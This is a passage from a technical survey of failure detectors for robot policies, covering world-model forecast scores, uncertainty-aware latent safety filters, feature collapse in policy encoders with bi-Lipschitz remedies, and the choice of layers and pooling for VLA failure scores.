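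The next table gives ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy on three simulated benchmarks. Successful rollouts average about 250 steps on the first, 1,500 on the second and 8,600 on the third. The third benchmark consists of household tasks for a mobile robot. Gauge is a one-class detector that uses the embeddings of a video world model.

| Detector | LIBERO-Long | ManiSkill-Long | BEHAVIOR-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
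| Foresight | 89% / 94% | 84% / 80% | 76% / 78% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 91% / 88% | 82% / 74% | 72% / 64% |
| RND | 90% / 83% | 83% / 68% | 65% / 54% |
| Gauge | 88% / 81% | 80% / 77% | 61% / 60% |

Foresight's advantage is clearest on the longest tasks. On the other two, its ROC-AUC is about level with those of SAFE-LSTM and RND. The balanced accuracies are probably somewhat inflated for every detector, because the researchers chose each detector's false-alarm target by its balanced accuracy in cross-validation. The transformer also receives each step's position in the rollout, while the baselines have no step counter, so the transformer's score can depend on elapsed time.

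Foresight does not need access to the policy's activations, so one detector can in principle work for several policies. On a real tabletop arm, a detector trained on rollouts of $\pi_{0.5}$ had a ROC-AUC of 94% on rollouts of ACT, a smaller imitation policy. A detector trained on ACT had a ROC-AUC of only 56% on $\pi_{0.5}$. Zhang and colleagues suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$ often recovers after missing an object and ACT does not, so a detector trained on ACT learns to treat a miss as a failure.

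None of these results shows that the forecast contains more information about failure than the present embedding does. *FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. The researchers froze VLA-JEPA, a VLA trained together with a latent world model, and trained a readout with 33,985 weights on the internal state of its dynamics model. On held-out rollouts of seven simulated tasks, this readout reached a ROC-AUC of 85.7%, compared with 83.1% for a readout of the dynamics model's input, before any prediction. Most of the useful information was therefore already in the input. The researchers cut all rollouts of a task to the same length, so neither readout could benefit from failures running longer.

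FARM was more accurate than SAFE-MLP on seen tasks (84% against 78%) and on three unseen ones (66% against 56%). On the unseen tasks, a simple check of whether consecutive action chunks agreed, which needs no training, did slightly better than FARM, at 68%. On SAFE's real-robot rollouts, the readout trained in simulation was close to chance, at 52%. Retraining it on some of those rollouts raised its accuracy to 76%.

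### Predicted success in states the model never saw

A world model can predict that a robot will be safe when the robot is actually about to fail. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car that must stay out of a purple rectangle. No training recording showed the car entering the rectangle. Given a series of actions that would drive the car in, the model predicted images of the car jumping to a safe place.

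The model is trained to make predictions that match the recordings, and here every recording showed the car outside the rectangle. The loss does not penalise wrong predictions for inputs that never occur in training. Given such an input, the model tends to output an embedding like those it has learned to produce, which represent safe states. A failure classifier would correctly label the predicted state as safe, but the car would not be in that state.

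This matters for a latent safety filter, a program that overrides the policy when its next action looks dangerous. Such a filter needs to know whether the robot can still avoid failure. Let $\ell(z)$ be a classifier's safety margin, negative for failure. The safety value of an embedding is

$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\; \max_{a}\,V(\hat z_{t+1})\Big\}$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Suppose a robot has pulled a block halfway out of a stack. The stack still stands, so the margin is $+1$, but every possible action will topple it, with a value of $-1$. The safety value is then close to $-1$, although nothing has fallen yet. The filter computes $V$ for the predicted result of the policy's action. If $V$ is too low, it replaces the action with the one that has the highest value.

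Taking the maximum over actions makes false predictions of safety more harmful. If nine actions are correctly valued at $-1$ and a tenth is mistakenly valued at $+1$, the maximum is $+1$ and the filter chooses the tenth.

Seo and colleagues respond by treating any highly uncertain prediction as a failure. They train an ensemble of $K$ networks, each of which takes the present embedding and action and predicts a normal distribution $p_k$ for the next embedding. Their measure of uncertainty is

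$$u = H\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k p_k\Big) - \tfrac1K\sum_k H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\log\!\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

The first term is the entropy of all the predictions mixed together, and the second is their average entropy. The difference is zero when the networks agree, even if they all predict a noisy outcome. Suppose two networks predict means of $-2$ and $+2$. If both predictions have a standard deviation of 1, they barely overlap and $u$ is 0.67. If the standard deviation is 10, the gap is small compared with the expected noise and $u$ is 0.02. The variance of the two means is 4 in both cases. Conformal calibration on held-out recordings sets the threshold for $u$.

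One might instead check whether the predicted embedding has a low density under a flow model. This misses the jumping car, because the predicted embedding looks like an ordinary safe one. Seo and colleagues tested the alternatives on a car whose training data included no failures at all:

| Uncertainty check | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states treated as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the embedding alone | 56% | 1% |
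| Density of the embedding and action together | 87% | 2% |
| Ensemble disagreement, $u$ | 95% | 7% |

In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. It failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty and 20% with the full method. The full method overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the filter that ignored uncertainty, and 8% of its attempts ran out of time, compared with 1%.

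Ensembles can also miss errors, because networks trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong answer. Seo and colleagues note that a world model can be inaccurate even in familiar situations. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this by measuring the prediction error during the run and adjusting the safety value to allow for it. Under familiar conditions in a simulated task with a Franka arm, this filter had the fewest failures of the methods compared and a similar success rate.

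### Comparing the forecast with the outcome

The simplest score of the second kind is the prediction error, $\lVert z_{t+1} - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert^2$. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. The world model has only 570,000 trainable weights and works on embeddings from Cosmos, Nvidia's pretrained video tokenizer. It learned only from successful recordings. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next embedding. The average of these standard deviations is a second score, which is available before the next embedding is observed.

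The predicted uncertainty flagged 95% of failures, logpZO 91% and the prediction error 88%. Each wrongly flagged 12 or 13% of successes. These differences mean little, because the test set had only nine failed and seven successful recordings. A person also controlled the robot remotely, so the failures were not those of a learned policy.

The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes detectors of this kind as runtime verifiers that compare predicted transitions with observed ones. It includes Foresight, although Foresight computes its score from the predicted embeddings without measuring how far they are from what actually happened.

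### FoMo-FD: a detector for surgical robots

FoMo-FD, the detector in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, was tested on a much larger scale. The paper appeared in July 2026, and a journal accepted a revised version in November. The detector monitors a fixed camera and a wrist camera separately. For each view, it computes features with DINOv2, the pretrained image encoder that the policy also uses, and compresses them to 2,048 numbers with a VAE.

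The world model takes four successive embeddings and the next four actions the robot commands. It learns the distribution of the embedding after those actions, using flow matching on successful demonstrations. Once the robot has executed the actions, the program runs the flow backwards from the observed embedding to noise $\hat\epsilon$ and computes the score $\lVert\hat\epsilon\rVert^2$. Each score therefore covers a window of eight steps. This is logpZO applied to a change over time instead of a single observation.

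Unlike the prediction error, this score accounts for how much the outcome normally varies. The Mahalanobis distance differs from the Euclidean distance in a similar way, except that here the normal variation depends on the preceding images and the commanded actions.

The researchers trained separate policies and detectors for four tasks. Two tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, were simulated. The other two, retracting tissue and inserting a shunt, used a real surgical robot and synthetic tissue. Each threshold was the highest score in 19 successful rollouts, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of at most 5% per view. The test set had 80 successes and 320 failures of 20 types, such as dropped needles, blood on the lens and a frozen camera. The policies produced 90 of the failures on their own, and the researchers induced the other 230.

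| Score | Wrist camera: detection / false alarms | Fixed camera: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6% / 2.5% | 46.2% / 0% |
| FoMo-FD without actions | 83.4% / 3.8% | 46.9% / 2.5% |
| Prediction error, same world model | 19.7% / 7.5% | 23.4% / 1.2% |
| Forecast uncertainty, same world model | 4.1% / 0% | 1.6% / 1.2% |
| logpZO on single observations | 61.9% / 2.5% | 47.2% / 2.5% |
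| RND on single observations | 42.2% / 2.5% | 25.0% / 1.2% |
| Vision-language model (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 17.8% / 16.2% | 20.3% / 12.5% |

Two action-based scores, the entropy of sampled chunks and the disagreement of three policies, detected 29% and 32% of failures. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD performed far better than every other method, averaging a 93.4% detection rate and a 4.7% false-alarm rate across four training runs. It detected 99% of the induced failures and 88% of the natural ones, so its overall detection rate depends partly on how many failures the researchers induced.

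The surgical study measured forecast uncertainty differently from Ward and colleagues, so its poor result does not necessarily contradict theirs. It used the spread of 16 samples from the flow, while their model predicts standard deviations directly. Forecast uncertainty also doesn't measure what happens afterward. If the model predicts with high confidence that the needle will stay in the gripper and it falls, the uncertainty can remain low even though the outcome is highly abnormal.

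Knowing the commanded actions helps FoMo-FD detect a frozen camera. A repeated frame looks normal on its own, and a still scene is normal unless the robot is commanding a movement. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD detected 9 of 10 such failures when given the actions and 2 without them, while logpZO detected 1.

A score based on changes can miss a scene that was abnormal from the start, because the next few steps may follow normally from it. When the needle began in an unfamiliar place, FoMo-FD with the fixed camera detected 3 of 20 failures and logpZO detected 19. Accepting an alarm from either score raised the fixed camera's overall detection rate from 46% to 64%, with no false alarms among the 80 successes.

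### How early the alarms came

The obvious reason to forecast is to gain time, but few of these studies measured how much time they gained.

| Detector | What the study measured about timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Average gap between alarms and human interventions, in either direction | 24 to 89 steps |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Examples only | No measured warning time |
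| Seo and colleagues | Failures prevented | No measured warning time |
| Foresight | Example rollouts | Alarms before the end of the rollout |
| FARM | ROC-AUC from the first part of each simulated rollout | 75% after a quarter, 82% after three quarters |
| Ward and colleagues | One example recording | Score rose before the robot dropped the cable |
| FoMo-FD | Delay from failure onset to alarm, wrist camera | 0.98 seconds after onset |

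The gap in the 2023 study does not distinguish early alarms from late ones, so it measures agreement with the human supervisor, not advance warning. In Ward and colleagues' example, the uncertainty also rose during three abandoned attempts to grasp a cable, none of which was a failure. An operator could not have told from the rise in uncertainty alone that the robot was about to drop something.

FARM's result after a quarter of the rollout is the best evidence of an early signal, but it pools seven tasks, so part of it may reflect which tasks fail most often. FARM's scores for two of the three real robots use the end of each recording, so they don't measure early warning.

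FoMo-FD's detection delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens to 3.4 seconds for a needle in an unfamiliar place. Some delay is unavoidable because the real robots update about ten times a second, so a four-step outcome takes 0.4 seconds to arrive. In this study, a failure counts as detected only if an alarm occurs at or after the onset, so the detection rates cannot be compared with VLA-TuG's, which reward early alarms.

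## When different scenes get nearly the same embedding

A failure score can respond only to differences that the encoder preserves. In feature collapse, an encoder maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same embedding, so any score that uses the embedding can treat an unfamiliar scene as familiar. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term in work on image classifiers.

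Suppose each scene is described by two numbers and the encoder outputs their sum, $h(x) = x_1 + x_2$. The scenes $(1, 1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(100, -98)$ then all get the embedding 2. If $(1, 1)$ is common in successful rollouts and so scores as normal, a distance, a flow and a probe will all give the other two scenes the same score. A better score or more rollouts cannot help, because the encoder discards the difference between the scenes before the score is computed.

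Collapse can also be partial, which hurts some scores much more than others. An encoder that outputs $(x_1, 0.01\,x_2)$ keeps the second number but shrinks it a hundredfold. If both numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in successful rollouts, the scene $(0, 5)$ is very unusual, but its embedding $(0, 0.05)$ is close to the mean in Euclidean distance. The Mahalanobis distance undoes the shrinking and gives $0.05/0.01 = 5$. Adding $\lambda = 0.01$ to each variance to stabilise the covariance matrix reduces this distance to about 0.5.

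### The bi-Lipschitz condition

An encoder $h$ avoids collapse if it satisfies the lower half of the bi-Lipschitz condition:

$$L_1\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x - x'\rVert, \qquad 0 < L_1 \le L_2$$

The lower bound keeps the embeddings of different inputs apart. The upper bound limits how far a small change in the input can move an embedding, so slight camera noise cannot move it as far as a real failure would. The sum encoder satisfies the upper bound with $L_2 = \sqrt{2}$, but it violates the lower bound for every positive $L_1$ because $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$ are $\sqrt{2}$ apart and have the same embedding.

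*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data. Ordinary classifiers are not distance-aware because their confidence depends on an input's distance from the boundary between classes, so it can be very high even far from all the training data. A failure score can be distance-aware only if the encoder preserves distances between inputs and the score measures distance in the embedding space.

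The condition also depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. Ideally, two scenes would be far apart only if they differed in meaning, but pixel distance does not work this way. An encoder that preserved pixel distance exactly would give too little weight to small objects, as a reconstruction error averaged over pixels does.

### Why imitation training may cause collapse

End-to-end training adjusts a policy's encoder and action head together to minimise the error in the predicted actions, as *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (2024) describes. This loss rewards the encoder only for representing information that helps predict the demonstrator's action.

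van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the problem with two standard normal inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label that depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it treats $(1, 1000)$ exactly like $(1, 0)$. If $x_2$ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about such a value. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which unusual values matter.

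The action loss allows collapse but does not require it, while some other training objectives reward it. Deep kernel learning, for example, feeds a network's embeddings into a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain away from its training examples. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows that late in training, its training objective mainly rewards a small determinant of the matrix of similarities between embeddings. For two embeddings with similarity $k$, that determinant is $1 - k^2$ before adding noise, and it falls to zero as the embeddings merge.

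In their tests, one such model classified 94% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but did no better than chance at telling those pictures from house numbers (a ROC-AUC of 50%). A version with a bi-Lipschitz constraint reached 96% on both measures. The two versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain. But the first result shows that high accuracy on familiar data does not rule out severe collapse, and neither would a robot policy's high success rate on familiar scenes.

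Discarding information also has benefits. *CIVIL* (2025), a study of visual imitation learning, argues from a linear model that a robot learns more efficiently from a minimal set of features. With few demonstrations, an encoder that keeps every visual detail gives the action head more irrelevant patterns to fit.

### Effects on detection and false alarms

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the spill-cleaning policy had trained only with white and grey towels. An encoder that ignored colour would give a green towel nearly the same embedding as those towels, which would avoid a false alarm. But the training that made the encoder ignore colour might also make it ignore a change that matters, such as a more slippery fabric.

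| Unfamiliar change | Encoder keeps the difference | Encoder discards the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as a new towel colour | The score may raise a false alarm | The score correctly stays low |
| Harmful, such as a slippery towel | The score may give an early warning | The score stays low until the consequences become visible |

Collapse therefore lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, and whether it helps overall depends on which changes the robot encounters. In a diffusion policy, an action-based score cannot detect the missed changes either, because the action head receives the scene only through the embedding. If the embedding does not change, neither does the distribution of planned actions. The detector may still catch the failure once the towel slips, if the new scene has an unfamiliar embedding.

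Xu and colleagues' tests with changed towels provide some indirect evidence about what real encoders keep. Some scores flagged nearly every rollout in these tests, which suggests that the embeddings had not lost the changes completely. But the robot's slower, jerkier movements could also have raised the scores.

### Remedies from image classification

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed several ways to make classifiers distance-aware without running an ensemble. The first was deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020. DUQ learns a centroid for each class and uses the distance to the nearest centroid as its uncertainty. Let $K_c$ be the similarity between an input's embedding and the centroid of class $c$. To discourage collapse, training adds a two-sided gradient penalty:

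$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c \big\rVert^2 - 1\Big)^2$$

The penalty grows if the summed similarity changes too much or too little when the input changes. A one-sided penalty, which applies only when the similarity changes too much, worked much worse in tests because a constant function incurs no penalty.

Even the two-sided penalty does not rule out collapse. If it were applied directly to the encoder $h(x) = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the penalty would be zero because the gradient has length 1 everywhere, yet $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$ get the same embedding. The DUQ researchers acknowledge this gap and call their explanation of why the penalty helps speculative. DUQ was also hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that it failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet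 until the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation.

Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input. After every training step, the program estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix stretches any vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen limit. This gives only an upper bound, and the lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output: $h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)$. If $g_l$ changes at most $\alpha$ times as fast as its input, with $\alpha < 1$, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs:

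$$\lVert h_l(x) - h_l(x')\rVert \ge \lVert x - x'\rVert - \lVert g_l(x) - g_l(x')\rVert \ge (1-\alpha)\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The guarantee weakens with depth because the factors multiply. Ten blocks keep at least 35% of the original distance when $\alpha = 0.1$, but may keep as little as 0.1% when $\alpha = 0.5$.

Real encoders do not fully meet the assumptions either. The 2021 study of deep kernel learning found that batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, can stretch its input by a factor of up to about 12, so the study's method limits those layers too. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) points out that the argument does not cover layers that reduce the number of dimensions, because the block can no longer add its input unchanged. Image encoders in robot policies reduce tens of thousands of pixel values to a few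 hundred or a few thousand numbers. These encoders could still keep apart the scenes that occur in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

SNGP, a method by Liu, Lin and colleagues, combines spectral normalisation with an approximate Gaussian process as the output layer. They tested each part separately by measuring how well a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 identified CIFAR-100 pictures as unfamiliar. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.84 for an ordinary network, 0.86 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.89 with the Gaussian process alone and 0.91 with both. Spectral normalisation helped, but less than the Gaussian process did.

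Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) is the closest of these methods to the one-class scores for robots. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian to the embeddings of each class. A low density marks an input as unfamiliar. The method is still in use, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes both DDU and DUQ.

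### Detecting novelty but not errors

DDU recognised unfamiliar datasets better than DUQ and SNGP in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests. Postels, Segu and colleagues then tested whether such scores can be used to separate a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones as conditions change, which is closer to predicting a robot's failures (*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2021). They used CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and simulated driving scenes with fading light and increasing rain. All figures in the table are ROC-AUCs.

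| Uncertainty score | Familiar or unfamiliar: CIFAR-10 against house numbers | Correct or wrong: corrupted CIFAR-10 | Correct or wrong: changing driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary classifier's output | 94% | 78% | 85% |
| DUQ | 94% | 77% | Training failed |
| SNGP | 94% | 83% | 85% |
| DDU | 98% | 67% | 47% |
| Ensemble of networks | 98% | 85% | 86% |

The first column comes from Mukhoti and colleagues and the other two from Postels and colleagues, who used different networks. DDU was the best single-network method at recognising unfamiliar pictures but the worst at recognising errors, where it did slightly worse than guessing on the driving scenes. Postels and colleagues explain that an embedding contains much information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct, and a density score is affected by all of it. SNGP did better, probably because its uncertainty also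 depends on how close the prediction is to the boundary between classes.

Stronger bi-Lipschitz regularisation did not reliably improve novelty detection or error recognition. The researchers suspect this is because the regularisation preserves pixel distances, which mean little for images.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints improved novelty detection on simple datasets, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on microscope images of tissue. They also made classifiers less accurate under changed conditions. For example, a network forced to represent colour did worse on digits with new colours. Similarly, a robot's policy might handle a green towel less well because its encoder has to represent the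 towel's colour.

Another remedy is to add a decoder that reconstructs the input from the embedding. Charpentier and colleagues found that this did not prevent collapse, since some features unrelated to the labels still vanished. But in Postels and colleagues' tests on rotated digits, a reconstruction loss was the only regularisation whose strength clearly correlated with better recognition of errors. Reconstruction may therefore improve an error-detection score without preserving every unusual detail.

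### What robot experiments have measured

*JEPA Policy* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for collapse in robot encoders. Its policy predicts a chunk of actions together with the embedding of a camera image taken a fraction of a second later. An encoder could make the second prediction trivial by giving every image the same embedding.

The researchers therefore examined 42 training runs across seven simulated tasks, including matched policies that predicted only actions. For each encoder, they embedded 4,096 samples and measured the share of variance outside the 32 directions with the most variance. They had decided in advance to treat a share below 5% as a sign of low rank, meaning the embeddings vary in only a few directions.

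No encoder collapsed completely. On two LIBERO tasks, one with mugs and one with moka pots, some encoders reached or crossed the 5% boundary, including those trained only to predict actions. When the researchers trained one policy without the action loss, the share fell from 17% to 0.14%, and the average cosine similarity between two embeddings rose from 0.02 to 0.92. This was a single run on one task, but *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a toy world with a moving dot. A model trained only to predict its next embedding gave every image the same embedding, and adding a loss for predicting the action prevented this.

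Action prediction thus seems to protect an encoder against total collapse. The concern about imitation training remains, because the action loss preserves only the information that helps predict actions. For example, an encoder that maps $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ to $(x_1, x_2)$ discards $x_3$ even if it uses both of its output directions fully. The *JEPA Policy* audit measured how widely the embeddings of familiar scenes spread, but not whether unfamiliar scenes get similar embeddings. Its encoders also started from random weights, so the results may not apply to the pretrained encoders of VLAs.

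A remedy can also damage the policy. *JEPA Policy* added a regulariser that pushes embeddings towards an even spread in all directions, and success rates fell on all five tasks. The rate for preparing coffee fell from 78% to 13%, and the rate for the moka pots fell to zero. The paper tested only one strength of the regulariser, so a weaker one might do less harm. The tests of DUQ, SNGP and DDU described above used images and text, so they don't show how distance-aware training would affect a robot policy.

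### An experiment to test for harmful collapse

A direct test is to give a trained policy's encoder pairs of scenes that differ in only one respect. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) recommends this kind of test for collapse on chosen features. In a simulator, an engineer could change only the colour of a towel, the width of a hole or the position of a handle. Running the policy in both versions would show which changes are harmless and which cause failures.

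The engineer would then train a small nonlinear classifier to tell the embeddings of changed scenes from those of unchanged ones, and test it on new layouts. A second classifier, working on the raw images, would confirm that the change is visible at all. Comparing the first classifier with a one-class score separates two problems that look the same to an operator:

| Classifier on embeddings | One-class score | Likely explanation |
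|---|---|---|
| Cannot separate the scenes | Cannot separate them | The encoder has discarded the difference |
| Separates them | Cannot separate them | The embedding contains the difference, but the score gives it too little weight |
| Separates them | Separates them | There is no harmful collapse for this change |

In the first case, the engineer would have to change the encoder or add another source of information. In the second, a different score could fix the problem without retraining the policy.

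To compare remedies, the engineer could train three policies on the same demonstrations: one with the action loss alone, one with an added reconstruction loss and one with spectral normalisation. Each would need several random seeds, since the differences may be small. The comparison should report the policy's success rate, the detection rate on harmful changes and the false-alarm rate on harmless ones. An encoder that keeps every difference might detect more harmful changes but also lower the success rate and raise more false alarms.

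## Choosing the layer and the feature extractor

A VLA computes thousands of vectors for every camera image, and an engineer must choose which to use in a failure score. Vectors from the image encoder mostly describe the scene, while vectors from the action head mostly describe the planned movement, so the choice affects which failures the score can detect. Few researchers have compared the options while keeping everything else the same. In the most complete comparison, on OpenVLA, many of the deeper layers worked about equally well.

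### Where an embedding can come from

| Source | What the embedding probably reflects | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's image encoder | Objects, their positions, lighting | The instruction and the planned movement |
| Middle layers of the language backbone | The scene combined with the instruction | Details of the planned movement |
| Last layer of the language backbone | Whatever training taught the backbone to output, which in OpenVLA is the next action | Visual detail that does not affect this output |
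| Action head | The planned movement and, in diffusion and flow policies, the random starting noise | Parts of the scene that do not affect the movement |
| Separate pretrained vision model | General visual detail | The instruction, and any error in how the policy represents the scene |

These expectations are based on how the networks work, and the details of an architecture can change them. In many language backbones, for example, each token receives information only from earlier tokens. If the image tokens come before the instruction, their embeddings cannot reflect the instruction at any layer. A score computed from only those tokens could not detect that the robot was reaching for a mug when it should be reaching for a bowl. In Podolinsky and colleagues' data, acting on the wrong object made up 37% of GR00T's failures on LIBERO-X.

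Action heads also differ in how they get information from the backbone. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes two designs. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the action expert shares its attention layers with the backbone. GR00T N1.7 uses separate cross-attention layers, and by default its action head attends to the instruction tokens only in every fourth layer. An engineer who takes an embedding from an early layer of that action head should check whether the head has attended to the instruction by that layer.

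Mechanistic studies disable parts of a policy to find which ones its behaviour depends on. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) did this with an earlier version of GR00T, N1.5. Zeroing any one of the 16 layers in the action head reduced the success rate to 0% on every LIBERO suite, while zeroing layers that process the vision-language features left the success rate at 40 to 80%. *VLA-Trace* (2026) blocks information in single layers and in windows of three, five or seven neighbouring layers to test whether a policy's dependence on its inputs is concentrated or spread out across layers.

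Such tests measure how much control depends on a layer, not how well its activations predict failure. A layer can be essential for moving the arm even if its activations look the same in successful and failed attempts. Zeroing a layer also gives all later layers inputs that never occurred in training, so a total loss of control doesn't show that the layer contained uniquely important information.

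### Merging many vectors into one

Most of these sources produce many vectors per policy call, but a failure score usually needs one. *SAFE* considers four ways to pool them into one: take the first vector, take the last, average them all, or join the first and last end to end. Suppose one coordinate is normally 1 for each of four planned actions, but is now 1, 1, 1 and 9. The first vector shows no change, the last shows a change of 8, and the mean shows a change of 2. Joining the first and last keeps the full change but doubles the length of the embedding.

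For OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST, the program pools over the tokens that encode an action. OpenVLA outputs one token for each dimension of the movement and ends with the gripper command, so the "last" pooling option selects the vector that produces it. For $\pi_0$, the program pools separately over the actions in the chunk and over the flow steps that generate it.

The flow step determines whether the features relate to an average plan or a specific one. At the first step, the input is pure noise, so the velocity points toward the average of all the action chunks that suit the observation. By the last step, the noise is almost gone, and the velocity depends on the particular chunk the policy is generating. Early features may therefore describe the situation better, while late features may better describe the movement the robot is about to make. *VLA-FAIL* uses the first flow step with a fixed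 noise vector, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses the last.

*SAFE* chose the pooling by grid search, together with the learning rate and regularisation strength. For SAFE-LSTM on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, the grid had four options for the actions, four for the flow steps, three learning rates and four regularisation strengths, or 192 combinations. The search ran separately for each detector and benchmark, so it did not produce one recommended pooling. On the real robot, *SAFE* skipped the search and gave every embedding method the mean over the tokens, taken after the network's final normalisation.

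The best direct evidence that pooling matters comes from *VLA-FAIL*, where giving each action position its own mean and covariance produced a large gain for one policy on one task.

Averaging over all tokens also gives little weight to inputs with few tokens. If two cameras contribute 256 tokens each and the instruction contributes 20, the instruction gets less than 4% of the weight. Podolinsky and colleagues avoid this by averaging each camera's tokens and the instruction's tokens separately. Even so, if an object covers four of a camera's 256 tokens and its movement shifts each of them by 8 in the same direction, that camera's average shifts by only 0.125.

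Some detectors also pool embeddings over time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* averages them over windows of four steps for OpenVLA and eight for $\pi_0$. *VLA-Scope* (2026) averages all embeddings since the start of the rollout and combines a compressed version of this average with features of the actions. A cumulative average is stable but slow to reflect a change, because ten abnormal steps after 100 normal ones make up only 9% of it.

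### A comparison of all 32 OpenVLA layers

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* trained a separate detector on the embeddings from each of OpenVLA's 32 layers and tested each one on LIBERO-10. Layers 20 to 31 generally gave higher and more stable balanced accuracy than the early layers, but the better layers were within about three points of one another. Averaging the embeddings over all layers matched or beat the best single layer, with 85.2% on seen tasks and 83.4% on unseen ones.

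A three-point gap is within the noise of such tests. On 75 failed and 75 successful rollouts, a detector with a TPR and TNR of 85% has a standard error of about three points in its balanced accuracy. The ablation also gives only balanced accuracy, so it does not show whether some layers detect more failures but also raise more false alarms.

Each layer in a transformer adds an update $u_j$ to its input, so the average over $L$ layers is

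$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{L-j+1}{L}\,u_j$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the input to the first layer. With 32 layers, the first update has a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 1/32. In the last layer's embedding, before any final normalisation, every update has a weight of 1. Averaging therefore emphasises what the early layers computed, and it can preserve information that later updates partly cancel. It also spares the engineer from choosing a layer for each policy, which is why the researchers adopted it for OpenVLA. For $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ they used the action head's features just before it outputs the velocity, and the ablation did not cover those policies.

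### Early warning signals in three OpenVLA layers

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether activations change just before a failure. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, with 100 episodes per condition. In one condition, a black rectangle covered part of the camera image and reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%. In another, the image shifted as if the camera were shaking.

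At each step, the program recorded an activation inside one layer's feedforward block during the pass that generates the last action token. The researchers fitted two linear scores on the occluded runs. They trained a logistic probe to separate steps shortly before a failure from much earlier steps and from steps in successful episodes. The second, simpler score projected the activation onto the difference between the average activations of failed and successful episodes.

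The ROC-AUCs below measure how well each score ranks the last steps before a failure above the other steps of failed, occluded episodes. They are not comparable with the rollout-level figures in *SAFE*. The last two columns show the logistic probe's results on runs with a normal image.

| Layer | ROC-AUC, logistic probe | ROC-AUC, difference of averages | Warnings per clean episode | Clean steps with an active warning |
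|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 66.6% | 3.97 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 80.1% | 58.5% | 4.32 | 3.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 65.4% | 3.32 | 2.6% |

Even the best probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per clean episode. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the step scores on these same clean runs, so it limited the share of steps with a warning, not the share of episodes. If warnings came at random moments, only about 4% of episodes would have none. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA also fails on clean images, but a robot that stopped at each one would rarely finish a task. A threshold based on each successful rollout's highest score would directly limit the share of successful episodes with a warning, but it would also detect fewer failures.

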